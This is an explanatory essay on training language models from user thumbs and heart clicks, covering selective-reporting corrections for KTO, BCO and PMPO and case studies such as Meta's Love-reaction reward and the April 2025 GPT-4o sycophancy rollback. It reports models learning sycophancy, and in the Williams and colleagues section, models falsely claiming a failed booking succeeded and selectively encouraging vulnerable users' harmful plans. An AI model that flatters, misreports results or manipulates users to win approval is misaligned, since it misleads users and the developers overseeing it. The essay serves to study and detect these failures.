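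The weights don't help with the business plan, where the blunt and flattering answers respond to the same prompt. Together they have 740 thumbs-ups and 1,000 thumbs-downs, so every thumbs-down gets a weight of 0.74. The flattering answer has 6.4 times as many thumbs-ups per thumbs-down as the blunt one, both before and after weighting.

As published in July 2025, *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* keeps the reward shift but not the density-ratio weights, so its experiments don't test the weights.

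### Why a prompt's reporting habits don't cancel

A shift that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels both in paired training and when a separate reward model supplies log-odds. With single verdicts, there is no second response to subtract, so the loss must include a substitute for the normalizing term Z(x).

KTO and BCO replace Z(x) with one number for a whole batch or dataset. *UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) avoids Z(x) by defining the reward as βh, which amounts to setting Z(x) to 1 for every prompt. It then converts this reward to a scale from 0 to 1 and fits it to a target of 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Each of the three methods applies one threshold to many prompts, so it can't adjust when users complain more readily on some prompts than on others.

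Suppose β = 1, the threshold is zero, and users approve of a response 80% of the time. If the reporting ratio is 1, the odds of a thumbs-up among the clicks are 4 to 1, and a model that fits them perfectly becomes four times as likely to write the response. If the ratio is 8, the odds fall to 1 to 2, and the model becomes half as likely to write it. The lost probability goes to other responses, which users may never have rated.

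The error also affects how the model chooses between rated responses. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one with 80% approval and the other with 50%. The model is equally likely to give either one before training, and both receive the same number of clicks. The table shows how often the model gives the better response after training with the classifier loss, again with β = 1.

| Reporting ratio for the prompt | Shared threshold of zero | Threshold fitted to the prompt |
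|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 80% |
| 8 | 92% | 80% |

Training on clicks gives the same result as paired training if each prompt has its own threshold. When prompts share a threshold, the model's probabilities can't match both scores because they must add up to 100%, so the result for each prompt depends on how readily users complain about it.

In a related theorem, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the best model and all paired preferences unchanged, but changes the values that KTO assigns to responses if the reference point stays fixed. They suggest that this sensitivity may help explain why KTO beats DPO by more when humans judge the responses. The sensitivity is also a weakness when training on a click log, because the added amount may come from users' reporting habits.

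Most prompts in a log have only one rated response, which is too little data to estimate a separate threshold for each prompt. A developer could instead estimate one threshold for each group of similar prompts, assuming that users report in the same way within a group.

### Adding the correction to the log-odds

If the developer has estimated the reporting ratio, a more direct correction is available for classifier losses such as BCO's. Among clicks, the log-odds of a thumbs-up are the log-odds of approval plus log(r+/r-). Call the estimate of this second term c. The developer adds it to the model's log-odds during training:

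loss for a thumbs-up = −log σ(βh − δ + c)

loss for a thumbs-down = −log σ(−(βh − δ + c)).

Since c already accounts for reporting, βh − δ only has to account for approval. The developer discards c after training, because users see only the language model's responses. For the business plan, the numbers are:

| | Blunt | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of a thumbs-up among clicks | −1.46 | 0.41 |
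| Correction c | −2.30 | 0 |
| What βh − δ has to fit | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| As an approval rate | 70% | 60% |

Correcting the loss makes it favor the blunt answer instead of the flattering one. The correction needs only the ratio of the two rates, and it gives no click a very large weight. Inverse-rate weights would count each thumbs-up on the blunt answer 500 times, so a few unusual users could strongly affect training.

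This correction solves the reporting problem for a shared threshold, but it doesn't account for some prompts being harder than others. If even the best answer to a tax question pleases only 60% of users, it will still get a lower reward than an average recipe that pleases more of them.

The developer also needs a value of c for every example. If the audit measured the ratio separately for blunt and flattering answers, a classifier must first sort the logged responses by tone. An audit of the whole log gives only one value, so it can't correct for any difference between the two kinds of answer.

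KTO needs the weights instead, because adding c inside its logistic function changes the size of each click's update but not whether a response's thumbs-ups outweigh its thumbs-downs. That balance determines whether training makes the response more or less likely.

### How β magnifies the remaining error

When the reward is the log-odds, training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(difference in reward / β). If r+/r- is ten times as high for one response as for another, the uncorrected error in the reward difference is log 10, and the odds are wrong by a factor of 10^(1/β). The table applies this to the odds of the flattering answer against the blunt one.

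| β | Error from a tenfold difference | Factor learned from clicks | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 120 million | 0.012 |

Developers stop training long before the model reaches the exact solution, so the last row is not a forecast. But a β of 0.1 is common. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend it as KTO's default, and the BCO experiments used it too. KTO doesn't follow this formula, but a smaller β also lets a response's probability move further before the loss on that response flattens.

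A higher β reduces the damage by reducing all learning from the clicks, good and bad, but it can't put the two answers in the right order. A lower β requires a more accurate audit. If the true ratio for blunt answers is 10 and the developer's estimate is 8, the odds are wrong by a factor of 1.25 at β = 1, 1.6 at β = 0.5 and 9 at β = 0.1. A developer with a small audit therefore has good reason to choose a higher β.

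### Learning from one kind of click

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, present a method from Google DeepMind called PMPO that doesn't convert clicks into log-odds at all. It seeks the model that maximizes

α × (average of log π over good responses) − (1 − α) × (average of log π over bad responses) − β × KL(π₀, π).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and either kind is enough by itself. The KL term averages over responses from the reference model rather than, as is usual, the model being trained.

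When α is 1, the method trains the model to imitate good responses and needs no KL term. Bad responses are harder to learn from, because the model can keep lowering their probability forever. The KL term stops this by heavily penalizing the model if it almost never writes something that the reference model writes often. The researchers found that learning from bad responses requires this term.

PMPO assumes that the labeled responses are samples from the reference model. A developer can meet part of this condition by using the deployed model as the reference. But users choose which of its responses to label, so the thumbs-ups overrepresent responses with a high r+. With thumbs-ups alone and β = 0, the new probability of a response is proportional to

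π₀(y|x) × q × r+.

Training on clicks multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the blunt one by 600/140, or 4.3, whereas training on approval alone would multiply them by 0.86. Weighting each thumbs-up by 1/r+ corrects this.

In this version, an error in r+ doesn't grow with 1/β. A tenfold difference in r+ multiplies the odds by ten, and a rate that varies only between prompts cancels out because the model's probabilities for each prompt add up to one. But the error compounds if the developer repeats the procedure with new clicks and the latest model as the reference. After three rounds, the flattering answer's odds would be 79 times what they were at the start.

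Unpaired training has also spread to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. Nobody can compute the exact probability of a text under such a model, so *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) substitutes an estimated lower bound in KTO's loss. With another language model as judge, the trained version of LLaDA-8B-Instruct beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons after training on one dataset and 62.3% after training on another. Removing good examples hurt more than removing bad ones. The method still needs the same corrections for selective clicks, because the datasets already had a label for every example and the reference point, the average reward in the batch, is again the same for every prompt in that batch.

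### Treating silence as a negative

All these methods can run on clicked outputs alone, but this discards 98.8% of the example log. If we instead count each unclicked output as a thumbs-down, KTO's balancing rule would set w+ between 249 and 374, and training would encourage responses whose thumbs-up rate is above a threshold between 0.27% and 0.40%. This favors responses with higher approval if r+ is the same for all outputs. If r+ varies, it also favors responses that prompt people to click, such as the flattering answer, which has a thumbs-up rate of 0.60%, compared with 0.14% for the blunt one.

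Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRec*, trained a model with KTO on real clicks and treated silence this way. Their model suggests follow-up requests in Xiaobu, a phone assistant from OPPO with over 150 million monthly users. A set of suggestions counts as good if the user taps at least one, and as bad otherwise. The researchers weight each set by the user's own click rate:

weight if the user taps = 1 − α × tanh((user's click rate − 0.07) / S)

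weight if the user doesn't = 1 + α × tanh((user's click rate − 0.07) / S).

Because tanh ranges from −1 to 1, α limits the size of the adjustment. S reflects the spread of click rates among users. The adjustment makes a tap count for more when it comes from someone who rarely taps, and silence count for more when it comes from someone who taps often. About three quarters of users have click rates below 7%.

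This is a sensible way to discount missing clicks from people who ignore all suggestions. But a low click rate can also mean that the user got poor suggestions, and the weights would then discount valid negative feedback. The weights also don't correct for differences between suggestions shown to the same user. The method also gives extra weight to taps on suggestions that operate the phone, which already get more taps. This extra weight reflects a decision about intended behavior and doesn't correct for selection.

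In live tests with randomly assigned users, ToolRec increased both the click rate and the total number of clicks over existing methods. Clicks are a reasonable measure of success for suggestions, because a tap means the user wants to make the request. A similar increase in thumbs-ups for chat would be much harder to interpret, because it could come from higher approval or from responses that attract more ratings.

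### Correcting silence inside the loss

Positive-unlabeled learning makes better use of unrated responses. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds its correction into BCO's loss in a method called C-BPO. The method trains a model to write like a particular user, treating that user's past texts as positive examples and other people's texts as unlabeled. Some of the other people's texts would also suit the user, and ordinary BCO would wrongly penalize them.

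A chat developer could use thumbs-ups as the positive examples and the whole log as the unlabeled pool. With p as the class prior and L+ and L− as BCO's losses for treating responses as good or bad, the loss would be

L+(thumbs-up) + max{0, L−(all) − p × L−(thumbs-up)} / (1 − p).

The second term is the earlier non-negative estimate of the loss on bad outputs, divided by 1 − p so that good and bad outputs count equally. If p is 80%, this multiplies any error in the estimate by five.

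Ma and colleagues also changed how BCO computes its threshold. They argue that a threshold based on each batch drifts toward the larger set when one set is much larger than the other. C-BPO therefore keeps a separate running average of the reward for each set and uses the midpoint of the two averages as the threshold. The drift could be severe in a click log with 250 outputs for every thumbs-up.

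C-BPO outperformed other methods on five writing tasks, measured by how closely the outputs matched what the user had written. This evidence doesn't transfer directly to chat. The positive and unlabeled texts came from different people, so the unlabeled pool wasn't strictly the mixture the theory requires. The researchers therefore reinterpret p as the degree of overlap between users' preferences. For thumbs data, the loss above also assumes a constant r+. If r+ varies, each thumbs-up needs its own weight, as in the method of Bekker and colleagues.

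### When to use a separate reward model

Training the language model directly on clicks avoids fitting a separate reward model, but it builds the correction for selective rating into the language model, where it can't be changed separately. If a later audit shows that the reporting ratio for blunt answers was 5 rather than 10, the developer has to train the language model again. With a separate reward model, the developer can subtract the new estimate of log(r+/r-) from the scores before the next training run, without refitting the reward model.

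The developer can also check a reward model before using it. If audited users approve of 70% of blunt answers and the corrected score is 40%, the mistake is easy to see. In a language model trained with KTO or BCO, the same mistake appears only as a change in the model's writing.

A reward model also makes it easier to use outputs that users left unrated. If separate data can distinguish approval from users' tendency to report it, the developer can jointly estimate approval and the reporting rates for thumbs-up and thumbs-down from all outputs, or use ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues designed for logs with only positive feedback. During reinforcement learning, the reward model can also score responses that no user has seen, whereas KTO and BCO, in their usual form, learn only from logged responses.

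That last advantage is also the main danger, because training will push the language model toward new responses that the reward model overrates. Meta used a separate reward model, which it trained to predict Love reactions. For a first attempt with a small audit, BCO with corrected log-odds is simpler and keeps training close to responses that users have rated. A separate reward model is better when reporting differs between many kinds of response and the developer expects to revise the estimates.

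## What models learn when optimized for clicks, and how to check

A reward model trained on uncorrected thumbs-ups predicts how often a response will get a thumbs-up. That rate is q × r+, so a language model trained on this reward can raise its score by writing responses that more users approve of or responses that make approving users more likely to click. The flattering answer to the business plan beat the blunt one in the second way. The thumbs-down rate is (1 − q) × r-, so it can fall because fewer users are dissatisfied or because dissatisfied users are less likely to click.

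Because the two factors multiply, higher approval can explain only a limited increase in thumbs-ups. If 80% of users already approve, raising approval to 100% would increase thumbs-ups by 25%, and any further increase must come from r+.

A higher r+ can reflect a better response. A user who goes from satisfied to delighted counts as approving both times, but is probably more likely to click the second time. But r+ also rises when a response ends on an emotional note or reaches users when they tend to leave ratings, and training on clicks rewards all three equally.

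### Love reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reactions from real users and tested it on live traffic. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of responses get one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would stay. When a user's heart ratio on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is only a correlation, since people who already like chatbots may both react more and stay longer.

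The reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, learned to distinguish responses that received a heart from those that didn't. The researchers used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Raising the share adds the same constant to every response's log-odds of a heart, so the model still learns how often users give hearts, not how often they approve. It scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time.

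The reward model also predicted well how the rate of hearts would change in live tests. The researchers used it to score responses to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. But the correlation isn't evidence that the model measures approval, because a version that made satisfied users quicker to react would have raised both its average score and its rate of hearts.

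Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. All three also used rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) based on expert annotators' comparisons.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
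| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Each version answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users, so the three received roughly 1,000, 1,100 and 1,280 hearts. The larger gain is far too big to be chance. The smaller one has a 95% interval from 0.7% to 19%, but this assumes that prompts are independent. Some users probably give many hearts, in which case the interval should be wider and may include zero.

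The trained versions' responses sounded more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but were about as long as before. They contained roughly half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user said hello and got a farewell. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the most weight on hearts replied to each message with a goodbye.

### How much of Meta's gain was reporting?

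In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Han and colleagues explain that users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. A goodbye doesn't improve the advice that came before it, so this looks like a difference in r+. But the goodbye may not cause all of the difference, because conversations that end politely have usually gone well, and the heart may be for the whole conversation. In that case, a goodbye in reply to a greeting would not earn a heart.

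Goodbyes can't account for much of the 28% increase in hearts. Even if every added "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone.

The effect of the warmer tone is harder to interpret. Users may approve of a cheerful chatbot more. They may also send a heart because it is the natural reply to an affectionate message, even if they would rate a plainer one just as highly. Both explanations fit the fact that the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where hearts were already most common. If more than 78% of users approved of the original responses, higher approval alone couldn't have produced a 28% increase in hearts, but the paper doesn't report an approval rate.

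The reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, since users tend not to react positively when a chatbot turns them down. Correcting for r+ wouldn't help, because many of these users would presumably say they disapproved. The researchers tried filtering unsafe examples out of the training data, but this had little effect, so they relied on the safety reward instead.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. Users may not know which answers are wrong and so approve of both kinds, or they may know but rarely bother to send a heart for a correct fact. The helpfulness score comes from a model of expert judgments, so its drop suggests that the responses got worse by the experts' standards, but doesn't show whether users noticed. Asking a random sample of users in each group to rate the responses would have separated these explanations.

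### Thumbs-ups in Meta's social chat

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained models to predict several user actions, including thumbs-ups, and concluded that such models are unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

They give four reasons. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict labels well by recognizing the kind of request. Finally, the models' predictions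 depended too much on the user's mood in earlier messages and too little on the latest response.

The last two problems mostly affect comparisons between prompts or conversations. The first two are more harmful because they can change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. A clarifying question may be the best reply to a vague request and still almost never get a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues eventually used the thumbs-up model only as an additional score when selecting responses for the training data.

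### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and in it OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), says the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment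 was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable responses.

By this account, the thumbs data contributed to the problem but weren't the only cause. Neither statement describes a test that removed only the thumbs reward, so we don't know how much of the problem it caused.

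The tests before launch missed the sycophancy for a related reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a small live test, users appeared to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive user signals, a decision it later called wrong. The live test used thumbs totals, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which measure what users like in the moment. If thumbs data favored flattery during training, the thumbs totals would have favored it again in the test.

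OpenAI's accounts suggest that many users liked the flattering responses, but they don't rule out a change in which users gave feedback. Users who found the praise ridiculous may have left without rating it, while pleased users clicked thumbs-up. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and says that behavioral problems can now block a release even when live tests look good.

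### Training on feedback from users who are easy to influence

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied many rounds of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Other language models simulated users who gave a thumbs-up to conversations they especially liked and a thumbs-down to ones they especially disliked. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this feedback with KTO, collected new conversations from the trained model, and repeated both steps until the feedback stopped improving.

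In one setting, people told a chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and at first all of them rewarded encouragement. The model started out giving sensible advice, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage them. In a political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and they tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, and also to talk users out of traveling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Both tactics avoid a thumbs-down, but users who were told the booking had succeeded find out later that it hadn't. A user's approval right after the conversation can therefore be sincere and still depend on a false belief.

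In a follow-up experiment, only some of the users in the first setting were easy to influence. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else good advice. Average feedback improved, and a developer looking at typical conversations would have found little wrong.

Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each training round often helped, but in the booking setting it shifted the model from lying to discouraging users from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the problem. When 2% of users were easy to influence, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests.

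These experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behavior, so the results don't measure how many real users would reward it. They show that a small group of such users can be enough for a model to learn the behavior, if the model can identify them.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

Studies with real participants provide better evidence about approval, especially when everyone gives a rating. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which outside readers had blamed the person asking for advice, then saw an AI response that sided with either that person or the outside readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic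 chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on average ratings.

| | Conflict they read about | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Selective reporting can't explain these results, because the researchers asked everyone for a rating. Clicks perfectly corrected for selective reporting would still have favored the sycophantic response. The first experiment is the clearer case of misplaced approval, because outsiders had judged the conflicts it used but not the participants' own conflicts used in the second.

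More flattery doesn't always bring higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary behavior with its behavior under three sets of instructions. One set told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two made it mildly or strongly sycophantic. They measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day workweek with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

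| | Accuracy under pressure | Result in the user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Lower than all others on respect and satisfaction |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from ordinary |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from ordinary |

Average satisfaction was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. A developer who chose between them by user ratings would pick the one that abandons correct answers more easily. In a second study, 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

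Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so participants may have objected to how the accurate version disagreed. They also measured accuracy and ratings in different tasks, so nobody knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, siding with the user's stated view on 72% to 80% of opinion questions, compared with half for a neutral model. Similarly, the sycophantic chatbot in experiments by Cheng and colleagues endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. In both studies, people gave lower ratings to a model that was less agreeable than the ones they probably knew.

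Real thumbs data show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked for Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, replacing the user's moral judgment, or taking over decisions that depend on the user's values. Conversations with each kind of risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. Conversations in which users adopted a false belief still had an above-average thumbs-up share. The share was well below average where users had acted on the advice or accepted a judgment against their own values. The second result is partly due to the method, because expressed regret was one of the signs. But it suggests that users give a thumbs-down when they realize something has gone wrong, and people who have come to believe something false usually don't realize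 it.

These comparisons use voluntary ratings, so differences in how readily users give ratings may explain some of the results. For example, a user who depends heavily on Claude may be more inclined to show appreciation. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make it unlikely that this explains all of the difference.

Adding a second reward doesn't necessarily correct the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invite the three kinds of harm, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more responses didn't much change how often the selected response was harmful, so a reward like this wouldn't have offset thumbs data that pushed a model toward harmful responses.

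### Comparing clicks, users and judges

A developer can separate these problems by measuring the same outputs in three ways:

1. Select outputs at random, as in an audit, and leave the usual thumbs buttons in place.
2. After users have had a chance to click, ask the selected ones whether the output was good.
3. Give the same outputs to judges who know the intended behavior and can check what the user couldn't.

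The gap between the thumbs-up share and the requested ratings measures selective reporting. The gap between the requested ratings and the judges' verdicts measures how far approval differs from intended behavior. In the example log, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would have only about 12 clicks, so the developer should count clicks across the whole log, which the sample represents.

The judges need better information as well as better guidelines. They should run any code they judge, and for a booking, they need to see whether the tool reported an error. A judge who reads only the conversation would believe the false confirmation just as the user did. Language models are cheaper judges, but Williams and colleagues found that these models detected open encouragement of harm much better than subtle steering. It helps to have two people judge some of the outputs independently, because a gap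 between users and judges means little if the judges disagree with each other.

This invented example compares 100,000 outputs from a model before training on clicks with 100,000 from after. The developer selected 1,000 outputs from each version and asked the users who received them for feedback, and all of them answered.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-ups | 400 | 820 |
| Thumbs-downs | 800 | 540 |
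| Thumbs-up share of clicks | 33% | 60% |
| Users approve when asked | 80% | 82% |
| Judges approve | 76% | 68% |
| Users approve, judges don't | 10% | 18% |
| Judges approve, users don't | 6% | 4% |

Approval rose by only two points, which is within the 3.4-point margin of error, even though the dashboard shows that thumbs-ups doubled and thumbs-downs fell by a third. The share of approving users who clicked thumbs-up (r+) rose from 0.5% to 1%, and the share of disapproving users who clicked thumbs-down (r-) fell from 4% to 3%. Nearly all of the increase in thumbs-ups came from users who were already satisfied and became more likely to click.

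The judges' approval fell by eight points, with a margin of error of about four points. The last two rows show where judges and users disagree. The share of outputs that users like and judges reject rose from 10% to 18%. These outputs are the ones to read first because they may contain confident mistakes, flattery or false reports of success. Outputs that only the judges like include valid refusals and unwelcome corrections. Comparing only the overall approval rates can hide both kinds of disagreement. If each kind made up 15% of outputs, users and judges would have the same approval rate.

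The developer can correct a reporting gap with new estimates of r+ and r-, but no correction to the clicks will close the gap between users and judges, because clicks are evidence of what users like. Closing that gap requires a separate reward for intended behavior, or a limit on how far training optimizes for clicks. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores high on helpfulness, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where it is appropriate.

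### Why one check isn't enough

In the example, the reporting ratio fell from 8 to 3 when the model changed. A developer who kept using the old ratio would calculate the odds of approval as (820/540) × 8, or about 12 to 1, and report 92% approval instead of 82%. A model trained on clicks is especially likely to cause this error, because training favors responses that users are more willing to reward and less likely to complain about. The developer should repeat the check for every new model, preferably while the old one is still running, with users randomly assigned to one or the other.

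Reporting can also change gradually after a release. The rise in potentially harmful conversations among rated Claude chats sharpened around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued over several months, whereas a direct effect of the new models should have appeared at once. It also occurred within individual high-risk topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the mix of users who leave feedback may have changed, and that users may share more as they get used to Claude. A check in the first week would miss most of this change, so the developer should repeat it a few months later.

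Random samples are also poor at finding rare harms. If a model misleads 2% of users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a random sample of 1,000 outputs will include about 20 misleading ones. The judges' approval would fall by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Severe cases of potentially distorted beliefs occurred in 0.076% of Claude conversations, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain one or none.

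The developer can look for such cases by sampling more heavily from topics where they are likely. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 report from Anthropic that found sycophantic behavior in 25% of relationship conversations and 38% of those about spirituality. Judging a few hundred outputs from each of these topics would be more informative than judging the same number from all traffic. Comparing the model's answers to the same question from users with different backgrounds would also help show whether it treats some users worse.

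### Warning signs between checks

The developer can detect some changes from the logs alone, by listing the phrases and habits that attract clicks in the training data and tracking how often each new version uses them. Researchers at Meta found no obvious exploitation when they read responses from the version with the smaller heart reward, but it said "bye" almost three times as often as the original. It would also be worth tracking whether the model asks fewer clarifying questions or uses more emojis.

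Another sign is a disagreement between reward models. For version 12 of Meta's social chat model, the win rate rose to 70.7% on user traffic but fell to 43.7% on internal conversations. In the live test, a measure of active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large difference between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign that training has gone too far. The 65% limit comes from a handful of releases of one product, so other developers would need to find their own.

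A fall in thumbs-downs is suspicious if other signs of trouble don't fall too. If users repeat their requests, correct the model in their next message or cancel what it ordered as often as before, they have probably become less willing to complain. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on this idea by predicting several user behaviors over different periods instead of a single reaction. If the model begins to exploit one of them, the developer can see which one and penalize it.
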